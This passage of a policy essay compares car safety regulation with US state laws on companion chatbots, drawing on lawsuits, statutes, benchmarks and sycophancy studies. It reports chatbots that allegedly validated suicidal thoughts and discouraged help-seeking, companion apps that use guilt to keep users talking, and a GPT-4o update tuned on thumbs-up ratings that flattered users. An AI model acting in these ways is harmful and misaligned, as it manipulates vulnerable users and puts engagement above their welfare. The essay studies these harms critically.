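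The argument is stronger against airbags than against belts. Drivers would have to get into potentially fatal crashes 82% more often to cancel the benefit of a belt that cuts deaths by 45% (1 ÷ 0.55 = 1.82), but only 16% more often to cancel an airbag's 14% benefit.

Many measurements of airbag effectiveness cannot show whether drivers with airbags crash more often. They compare deaths in frontal crashes with deaths in other crashes, where an airbag does little. If crashes of every kind increased, both numbers would rise and the comparison would miss the increase. In 1993 the Insurance Institute instead compared death rates in cars with airbags and in earlier versions of the same models without them. It found 16% fewer driver deaths in the cars with airbags, the same as its other method had given. This is decent evidence that extra crashes did not cancel much of the airbags' benefit, though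 it leaves out pedestrians, and the newer cars may have had other improvements.

The Institute had also observed drivers in four metropolitan areas in 1990 and found that those with airbags were just as likely to wear belts as those without. Other studies had mixed results on whether safety equipment made people drive less carefully. Steven Peterson, George Hoffer and Edward Millner reported in 1995 that people drove airbag-equipped cars more aggressively. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that higher belt use reduced deaths overall, with no significant evidence that people drove worse. In 2006 Clifford Winston, Vikram Maheshri and Fred Mannering found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on drivers' collisions or injuries, and suggested that people had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

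Drivers plausibly take somewhat more risk when they have safety devices, particularly ones they can feel working, such as better brakes. It is much harder to believe that riskier driving completely offsets the benefit of airbags, which most drivers never see inflate. Peltzman's claim is a good reason to measure deaths among everyone on the road, but it gives little reason to assume that safety rules accomplish nothing.

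### People the test leaves out

By 1996, passenger airbags had saved about five people overall for each one they killed, but they were making the front seat more dangerous for children. A product can do well on a test designed around one kind of person and still harm other kinds of people.

This has also happened with software that screens language for abuse. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap, Dallas Card and colleagues studied filters trained on posts that people had labelled as offensive or harmless. The filters were up to twice as likely to flag posts in African American English as other posts. The labels were biased too, and labellers marked fewer of these posts as offensive when the researchers drew their attention to the dialect. A company that checked its filter against the original labels could have got a good score while silencing some of the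 people the filter should have protected. The problem does not depend on the technology, though these filters are old by AI standards.

NHTSA responded by adding dummies, and a regulator of chatbots could do something similar. A crisis message that helps a frightened teenager may be useless to a nurse asking about an overdose, and a compulsory reminder that the chatbot is not human may hurt some isolated users. The regulator could test each rule with several kinds of user and set a limit on harm for each kind, so that a rule could not pass by working well for most people while harming a few too much. More tests would cost more, as carmakers complained when NHTSA proposed its new dummies. The agency responded by cutting the number of tests, but it kept the child dummies.

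## State laws on companion chatbots

About a dozen US states have passed laws on how companion chatbots must treat their users. These laws are the closest American counterpart to the passive-restraint rule. The early ones mostly required chatbots to remind users that they are talking to an AI and to refer people in crisis to help. In the autumn of 2026, California and New York went further by listing things a chatbot may not say to a child. Many of the requirements have not taken effect yet, so most of the evidence on whether they will work comes from experiments and simulations.

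### Deaths, lawsuits and settlements

The laws followed several deaths described in *SB 1119* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. Her family alleges that the chatbots manipulated her emotions and encouraged her to isolate herself. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, also died by suicide after using Character.AI, and his mother sued the company. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025. His parents allege that OpenAI's ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts for months, discouraged him from seeking help from his family and gave him advice on methods.

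These are claims in lawsuits. Chat logs can show what a chatbot wrote, and the Raine complaint quotes some of them, but proving that someone would have lived without the conversations is much harder. Character.AI and Google settled several cases in January 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*, but the settlements do not establish whether the chatbots caused the harm.

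In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to the main AI companies about chatbots that had flirted with children or encouraged them to harm themselves. They urged the companies to prepare procedures for recalling products if their dangerous flattery or delusional answers could not be stopped. ABC News reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer-protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

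Companies changed their products while these disputes went on. After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced that parents could link their accounts to a teenager's. Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18. The threat of liability therefore had an effect before most states had legislated. California's chatbot laws leave other legal duties in place, much as the 1966 Act preserved common-law claims against carmakers.

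### California's first law and the bill Newsom vetoed

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect the following January. The law, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition depends on what the system can do rather than how its maker sells it, so it can cover ChatGPT as well as Character.AI. The law excludes customer-service bots, some video-game characters and simple voice assistants.

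Besides the disclosure rule and the suicide protocol, SB 243 created three duties towards users whom the operator knows to be minors. The operator must:

- tell them that they are talking to an AI;
- remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

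From July 2027, operators must also report how many crisis referrals they issue each year. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

An earlier version of the bill required the three-hour reminders for every user, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*. It also required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do to keep people playing. Technology trade groups opposed that version. The final law dropped the requirement on rewards and kept the periodic reminders only for minors.

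Newsom vetoed a companion bill, AB 1064, which would have stopped companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of engaging in sexually explicit interactions. Gizmodo cites a report that technology companies had lobbied heavily for the veto. There was also a reasonable case against the bill. Almost any chatbot will occasionally do one of these things if people try enough wordings, so the only safe way to comply might have been to exclude minors altogether. Newsom promised to develop another bill the next year.

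### Twelve states with different rules

Twelve states probably had companion chatbot laws as of July, though published counts differ slightly. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives a total of twelve as of June but names only eleven. Alex LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* counts twelve as of July, the latest being Hawaii, whose bill was still awaiting the governor's signature when MultiState published its list. Adding Hawaii to the eleven states MultiState names also gives twelve.

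All of MultiState's states require reminders, but at different intervals.

| How often the chatbot must remind users that it is an AI | States |
|---|---|
| Every three hours, for all users | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| Every three hours, for minors only | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
| Every three hours for adults and every hour for minors | Connecticut, Washington |

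New York's first law has been in effect since November 2025. WSHU (2025), a public radio station, reports that the state will spend fines collected under it on suicide prevention. Every state on the list requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Connecticut and Rhode Island also require this for threats against other people, and Georgia and Washington for self-harm related to eating disorders.

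Most of the laws also require operators to take reasonable measures against sexual content, romance and emotional manipulation when the user is a minor. Some states require age checks to identify minors. Others apply the limits when the operator knows or should reasonably believe that the user is a minor, and a few apply some limits to everyone so that nobody has to prove their age.

According to *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, the companion chatbot laws in Oregon and Washington let individuals sue, and in Oregon they can sue for $1,000 per violation. Both laws take effect in January 2027, and those in Idaho and Nebraska take effect in July 2027.

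Companion chatbot bills have passed easily outside Arizona, where Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed one in June 2026. California's second law passed the state Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that New York's second law passed the Assembly unanimously despite opposition from technology and business groups. Congress has done little, and President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI. Chatbot companies have to follow each state's version of the rules, whereas carmakers have had a single federal standard since the 1960s.

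### What California and New York forbid

On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, which legislators named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. He also approved a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16, according to DanvilleSanRamon. Adam's Law lists fourteen kinds of behaviour that operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent when a child uses the chatbot (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). These include claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion, simulating romantic interest, discouraging breaks, encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and praising the child out of proportion to the context. Operators must assess the risks to children before releasing a new chatbot, and larger operators must later submit to independent audits.

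Most of this starts in July 2027. The law also deletes SB 243's duties towards minors, including the three-hour reminder, which it replaces with a notice that the operator must repeat "periodically". The law sets no later date for the deletion, so it would normally take effect on 1 January. On its face, the law therefore leaves California with no required regular reminder for minors in the first six months of 2027.

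Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the law gives operators more choice than that. When a threat is credible and imminent, an operator must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Once the operator knows from the conversations that the child has died or seriously self-harmed, it must tell a parent where practicable. The choice protects children who would be in danger if a parent found out, but a parent may learn of the threat too late.

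New York's second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans twelve "unsafe" features for users under 18. A chatbot may not suggest to a child that it is human or has feelings, claim a personal relationship with the child, express personal opinions, or flatter the child. It may not use what the child said about personal matters in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. The law's definition covers almost any general-purpose chatbot.

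The two laws treat mistakes differently. A company with good safeguards could comply with California's law even if its chatbot occasionally slips. New York's ban has no such qualification and covers a feature that produces a forbidden answer "at any point", with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Suppose a service has 1,000 failures a year, as in the earlier example of a 1-in-10,000 failure rate. If each one counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be

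1,000 × $25,000 = $25 million a year.

A giant company could absorb that cost, but it might force a small one to close. In practice, the attorney general would have to find the failures and decide to sue.

The technology trade association CCIA (2026) called the New York definitions "vague and subjective". Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, also thinks the line between ordinary conversation and forbidden behaviour is unclear. They are right about some of the twelve features. Flattery is as hard to grade as other kinds of sycophancy, and a chatbot that tells a child which of two essays is better may count as giving a personal opinion. The attorney general can settle such points by issuing rules, which operators will need soon.

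### Do reminders help?

Legislators require reminders that a chatbot is an AI on the theory that people who remember this become less attached to it. The best experiment on a related question suggests that most people have not forgotten. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the conversation, and a third saw the label and also read the chatbot's instructions, which told it to persuade people and to hide that aim.

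Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale in the group with no label, 13.1 points in the group with the label and 6.3 points in the group with the instructions. The label made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot either. Between 98% and 99% of each group knew they had been talking to an AI, so the label added almost no new information.

These were short conversations about politics, which are very different from a months-long relationship, but the explanation probably carries over because people who sign up for a companion app also know it is a chatbot. In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that this knowledge does not prevent strong attachments. According to UW-Milwaukee's summary, *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they argue that people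 often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them, so reminders could strengthen the attachment. Reminders could also make an isolated person feel more alone by pointing out that their only source of support is not a person.

This argument is plausible, but it is not trial evidence. The researchers also mention a young person whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot, but one case cannot show what a reminder would have done. They want research on when to send reminders and when to withhold them. An operator could do this fairly cheaply by randomly varying the timing and tracking users' moods, with a safety check for anyone who seemed to be getting worse. Until that research is done, the three-hour reminder looks like a weak measure, similar to the seat-belt buzzer, and it may harm a few people.

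A notice that explains a chatbot's purpose may be more promising. Reading the chatbot's instructions halved its influence, so telling users how a companion app tries to keep them talking might make those tactics less effective. But reading them also made people feel about five points colder towards the chatbot, which could hurt a lonely user. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that the effect of a notice may fade as people get used to it.

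### Crisis referrals

There is better evidence that crisis rules address a real problem. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested six products for Singapore's media regulator and FAR.AI, a research organisation. An AI model played six people, from a teenager to an elderly widow, who either had suicidal thoughts or were planning suicide. Another model, GPT-5.4, graded all 960 conversations, each 20 turns long, and flagged harmful behaviour, such as agreeing with hopeless beliefs or standing in for professional care.

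| Product | Conversations with at least five harmful flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bully character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best-friend character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The companion apps scored 5.4% on the researchers' measure of crisis referral, and the general chatbots scored 82.9%. The companion apps also did worse when the danger was greater. Replika averaged 6 harmful flags per conversation with users who had suicidal thoughts and 18 with users who had a plan.

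The exact percentages depend on GPT-5.4's grading. Six experts reviewed the definitions it applied, but checking its grades against human ones would have been more reassuring. The company that makes GPT-5.4 also makes one of the safest products. Still, the gap between 10% and 92.5% is too large for a slightly biased grader to explain. The simulated users were Singaporean, so the test does not show whether anyone broke an American law.

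A strict standard looks practicable because at least two widely used chatbots already handle conversations about suicide much better than the worst ones do. Carmakers, by contrast, could say in 1971 that nobody had a proven airbag. Companies whose chatbots do badly might reply that their users want a different kind of product, but that is a weak defence when the subject is suicide.

The results also suggest that a hotline number is not enough. Grok recognised the danger in 85% of conversations and still behaved harmfully in most of them. A rule that required only detection and referral would not address that behaviour, but California's protocol must also prevent harmful content. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) finds it unclear how effective the safeguards have to be to comply with the law.

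Liao and colleagues measured what chatbots wrote, but a referral helps only if the person uses it. California's annual reports will include the number of referrals but not whether people used them. A rising number could mean better detection, more distress or more false alarms. It would be more useful to know what share of people in danger received a referral and how many of them then contacted the service.

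### Romance, sentience and goodbyes

Bans on romance and on claims of feeling target behaviour that seems to keep people talking. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined chats from people who had, in many cases, exchanged thousands of messages with chatbots. After a message expressing romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average as after other messages. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its sentience also predicted longer conversations. These are correlations, though, and people who are already absorbed may be more likely to elicit such messages.

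*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an audit which found that five of six major companion apps used emotional manipulation, including appeals to guilt, when people tried to leave. These tactics significantly increased engagement. California's rule against discouraging breaks would cover these tactics when the user is a child. The rule is one of the better-targeted duties, because a tester can look for the behaviour at a known point in the conversation and few users would object to losing it.

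Longer conversations are not necessarily harmful, though. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people spent 21 days either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on their loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but a trial of that size could easily miss a serious harm that affects one person in a thousand, and those rare cases prompted the laws.

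Some users also get comfort and company from these products, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The case for banning a behaviour is therefore strongest when it offers the user little, such as trying to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye. The case is weaker for memory and expressions of warmth, which may be why a person values the product.

### What depends on the user, the parent and the age check

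The required behaviours bind the operator, but parental controls work only if a parent knows about them and links an account. California partly avoids this weakness by making the protective settings the default. For children, the chatbot's memory of past conversations and its push notifications are off, sessions are limited to one hour, and total use is limited to two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings.

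The formula of effectiveness times use shows why the default matters. Suppose these settings would prevent half of some harm among the children they cover. If parents had to switch them on and one in ten did, they would prevent 5% of it. Now suppose the settings are on by default, the operator correctly identifies 80% of children, and parents switch them off for a fifth of those. They would then prevent

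0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32%.

These numbers are invented, and estimating the benefit would require real figures on how many parents link accounts. But a default would have to be much less effective than an optional control to do less good.

The time limits are also the part of the California law most likely to annoy people. Because a general-purpose chatbot can count as a companion, a teenager could reach the limit halfway through writing an essay. Parents can raise the limit, which offers more relief than drivers had from the interlock, but this doesn't help a teenager whose parent never links an account.

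Protections for children depend on the operator's ability to identify them. SB 243's special duties apply only if the operator knows that the user is a minor, so a child who lies about their age may lose the protection. California's new law uses age information from the phone's operating system or app store. An operator that would rather not determine ages can give everyone the children's protections. New York requires operators to offer more than one way to check age, including one that does not need a government ID or that keeps the user anonymous. Operators there may accept a user's word only if the user claims to be a minor.

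Age checks also impose a duty on adults. In New York, an adult who will not prove their age must get the child's version of the chatbot, without flattery, opinions or much memory. Like drivers who had always worn their seat belts, these adults would be inconvenienced by a rule meant to protect someone else.

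## Changes to chatbot behaviour that users resented

The closest evidence of how users might react to the state rules comes from companies that changed popular chatbots voluntarily. OpenAI did this several times with GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT from May 2024 to August 2025. Users complained when an update made it flatter them too much, and protested when OpenAI replaced it with a model many found cold.

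### The update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem partly to a change in training. The company had begun rewarding the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and it thinks this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

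A small group of users tried the update before its release and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but the company trusted the users and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

OpenAI followed its users' ratings and had to withdraw the resulting update within days. It has not published the number of complaints, and the people who liked the update in the trial may not be the ones who objected to it later. Still, thumbs-up clicks were a poor guide to how people would feel about the model as a whole.

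### GPT-4o removed and restored

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. The programmer Simon Willison noted that the company gave no notice period (Willison 2025). OpenAI regarded the new model as safer. By the company's own measure, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies.

Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes that credited GPT-4o with helping its writer through anxiety and depression. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, relented the next day, writing "ok, we hear you all on 4o". By 12 August every paying subscriber had the model back, and VentureBeat reported that Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. ITPro's *OpenAI thought it hit a home run with GPT-5* reports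 that he also admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on for work "was a mistake".

OpenAI had changed several things at once, so this was not necessarily a revolt against a safer chatbot. It removed other models too, and it introduced an automatic system for choosing which version of GPT-5 would answer. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, treated that system as central to the backlash. The system also broke down on the first day, which by Altman's account made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

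The protesters seem to have had several grievances. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag #keep4o in the nine days from 6 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to demand rights or consent (27.7% against 14.9%). This link is partly unsurprising, since complaining about lost choice is close to demanding consent, but it fits the history of the interlock, which people hated partly because it was forced on them.

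Users also said that GPT-4o's successors had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this claim and found that they had not. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to campaign against its removal. If so, the behaviour that a regulator might want to limit helped cause the protests. This is a reason to be careful about judging the model's quality by them, although the users' distress was real either way.

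### How many people objected

The protest involved a small share of ChatGPT's users. The posts Lai collected came from 381 accounts. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages over eight months. These came from 6,270 accounts, or about ten posts per account. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, so Wu's collection included about seven accounts for every million users.

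These counts miss people who complained elsewhere or cancelled their subscriptions. Wu left out replies and reposts, and the posts had 58 million views. OpenAI could also see usage and cancellation data that outsiders could not. The company later attributed GPT-4o's return to feedback from "a subset" of subscribers on two of its paid plans, who wanted more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. A vocal minority therefore seems to have driven the August reversal, though it was probably much larger than the group that used the hashtag.

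Protest did not always work. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users fifteen days' notice. Wu found more posts around this retirement than at any other time, including the previous August, but OpenAI retired the model anyway. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That figure understates the model's following. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026), only paying subscribers could choose a model. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. And 0.1% of all users could still be several hundred thousand people.

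The February protest was larger but achieved less, so size cannot explain both outcomes. By then OpenAI had a better substitute. It said the complaints had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and let users adjust their warmth and enthusiasm. Families had also begun suing over deaths, which may have made the company less willing to keep an old model, though OpenAI did not give that as a reason. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users who were not satisfied with the substitute and tried to recreate GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the model was still available to software developers.

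### Safeguards that people noticed

Between those two episodes, OpenAI introduced a change much closer to what a regulator might require. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would pass sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before answering. The Decoder reported that the company first described this as a safeguard for "acute distress" and later extended it to any sensitive or emotional topic.

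Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said that its routing system switched models one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (full statement in Willison, 2025). Users could not turn the system off, and paying users objected that they had chosen one model and were getting another. One, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers".

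OpenAI defended this safeguard and continued to improve its handling of such conversations. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) reported that a new version of the default model had cut undesirable responses by 65% to 80%. These are the company's own measurements, but if they are roughly right, the safeguards were worth some irritation to users.

Like the interlock, the system interrupted many people who were in no danger. According to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*, OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and another 0.15% had conversations that explicitly indicated possible suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million users, each group would be about 1.35 million people. A filter broad enough to catch these users will also catch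 many people who are only sad or are writing a novel.

An older example is Replika, a companion app that removed erotic role-play in 2023. Lai summarises research in which users described the change as their companion's death and felt grief and betrayal. State laws that ban romantic role-play with minors could provoke a similar reaction among teenagers.

Users reacted more calmly to a less noticeable safeguard. In 2026 OpenAI had ChatGPT use short safety summaries of earlier context to recognise dangers that emerge gradually, and found that users had no meaningful preference for or against the change. OpenAI ran this test itself, and users may not have known what they were comparing. The result is still what one would expect from Haddon's preference for passive protection, since most users never had to do or notice anything.

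### Anger at a company and anger at a law

OpenAI restored GPT-4o in days, whereas Congress took about fourteen months to end the seat belt interlock. A company can easily reverse a product decision, so it takes much less anger to bring about a reversal. OpenAI's August reversal is therefore weak evidence that a similar rule would be repealed.

Users who dislike a chatbot can also switch to another. Wu found that only 2.3% of the posts were mainly about alternatives, perhaps because people thought no other model could replace theirs. But the risk of losing subscribers still gives a company a reason to listen to users. If a law imposed the same limits on every chatbot, switching would not help, and angry users would have to complain to legislators.

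Companies could also be more willing to accept a law that binds all of them. If only one company makes its chatbot less flattering, it may lose customers to a more flattering rival. A common rule removes most of that risk, as long as regulators can enforce it against small and foreign operators. None of OpenAI's episodes tested this.

### How much flattery people want

Experiments can separate the effects of flattery from those of other changes made when a company replaces a model. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. People rated sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones. In the two experiments for which the paper reports percentages, people also trusted the sycophantic AI 6% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar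 questions.

However, the live-chat experiment used a harsh chatbot for comparison. It had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). Few people would enjoy that, so the result does not show that people prefer flattery to a fair assessment of their actions.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked about a personal matter to three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and chose one to continue with. A majority, 54.6%, chose the sycophantic chatbot. They were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging one tended to cite its objectivity.

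Other research suggests that people like about as much flattery as they already get. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had about 400 people use one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini to discuss politics or get feedback on emails. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement, two were told to flatter, and one had no special instructions. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they did not rate either flattering version significantly higher than the ordinary one.

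Users approved of the accurate version less because of its independence. When a simulated user kept pressing it to accept a wrong answer, it was still right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most flattering one.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) also found no demand for more flattery. Its 1,500 participants found an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the standard one, which was about as sycophantic as the average of 54 other models.

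This would explain why users objected both to the April update, which increased flattery, and to the loss of GPT-4o, which reduced it. It also suggests that a rule capping flattery at about today's level would annoy few people, while a much lower cap would make chatbots seem cold. The level people prefer could change as they get used to different models.

### What flattery does to judgement

Cheng and colleagues also measured whether a sycophantic answer changed how people saw a dispute. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where other people had judged them to be at fault. In the third, they discussed a real dispute of their own. The table compares people who got sycophantic answers with those who got critical ones.

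| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to apologise or make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with the answer's tone varied | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with the answer labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Their own dispute, in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives, the most realistic case, but they were still large for one conversation. There was no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people more contrite rather than from flattery making them less so.

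Telling people that an answer came from an AI did not change these effects, which is another reason to doubt that compulsory reminders will do much. People can recognise flattery when asked to look for it. Participants in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) rated sycophantic chatbots as more sycophantic than others by 2.32 standard deviations, a very large difference. Yet people in Cheng's experiments often called a chatbot that agreed with them "objective" or "fair".

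Conlon and Schwardmann found a more reassuring result. Their participants made decisions about things like investments and gifts to strangers, some after talking to a chatbot and some without one. The standard chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning, but talking to it still moved people away from that leaning and narrowed the gap between opposing groups by 0.22 standard deviations. It also made people more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the outcome, 82.3% expected the gap to widen.

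The two results are compatible. A chatbot can give an investor useful information while flattering them, but in a quarrel it has heard only one side and may have little to add. Extra sycophancy did weaken the benefit in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, but the information outweighed that harm. The case for regulating flattery is therefore much stronger for personal advice than for chatbots in general, a distinction that New York's ban on flattering children does not make.

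Repeated use may matter more than any single conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 people either use one of the three chatbots every other day for three weeks or use none. Those with the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives afterward than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. The New York Times reported that in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

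### Users and voters

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast. Many of them presumably use chatbots and would be annoyed if theirs became less agreeable. These attitudes are compatible, because people judge a chatbot by the answer it gives them but may be thinking of other people's children when they consider AI as voters.

What people say they want from AI also differs from what they reward. Naveed and Fain found that participants marked down the accurate chatbot, but they also cite an international survey in which truthfulness was the value people mentioned most when describing what they wanted from AI.

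General worry about AI helps to explain the lopsided votes for state chatbot laws, but it is a poor predictor of how people will react to a particular rule. Respondents who think AI is moving too fast have not said whether they would accept a one-hour limit on a teenager's session or an age check for themselves. A useful poll would describe the rule and the burden it would place on the respondent. Even then, it might not measure how strongly people feel, which mattered a lot in the interlock debate.

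### Whether resistance fades

People often dislike a restriction less once they have lived with it. Ireland banned smoking in pubs and other indoor workplaces in March 2004. The International Tobacco Control project interviewed Irish smokers before the ban and again eight or nine months after it began. Their support for a total ban rose from 13% to 46% for pubs and from 45% to 77% for restaurants. Fewer than 40% of Stockholm residents supported the city's congestion charge shortly before a seven-month trial in 2006. That September, 53% of valid votes in the city's referendum were for keeping it.

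These examples are encouraging, but they come from policies that lasted long enough for people to get used to them. Massachusetts repealed its first seat-belt law within a year, so nobody could measure whether opposition would have faded. Smokers and drivers could also notice cleaner air and emptier roads, whereas a chatbot user who gets less flattery may never notice a benefit.

Evidence on chatbots themselves is limited. Posts about GPT-4o declined after its retirement in February 2026 but did not stop, and some people may have given up rather than accepted the change. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with the neutral chatbot felt slightly more understood by it over time. Those with the sycophantic chatbot started higher and rose faster, so the gap widened. However, the people with the neutral chatbot had not recently lost a more flattering one, and that loss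 was what upset GPT-4o's users.

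## How AI companies lobby over rules on behaviour

In 2025 most of the technology industry tried to stop American states from regulating AI. A year later OpenAI supported California's Adam's Law, and Google was helping shape chatbot bills in other states. Many of the companies' tactics resemble those carmakers used against passive restraints. One difference is that groups wanting stricter AI rules outspent the industry's groups in the 2026 elections.

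### Asking the governor for a veto

In September 2025 California's legislature sent Governor Newsom two bills on companion chatbots, SB 243 and the stricter AB 1064. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups led by the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, wrote to ask him to veto both. Ford's executives had similarly asked Nixon to hold back the airbag rule. Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064.

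For *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, Lima-Strong (2025) obtained the letters and added up the spending. In the first half of 2025, the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in California, while CCIA reported $60,000 and the American Innovators Network $40,000. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored AB 1064, reported about $94,000. These figures cover many bills and exclude both spending on the companies' own lobbyists and the summer, when lobbying was probably heaviest. OpenAI's lobbyists were among those who opposed AB 1064, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

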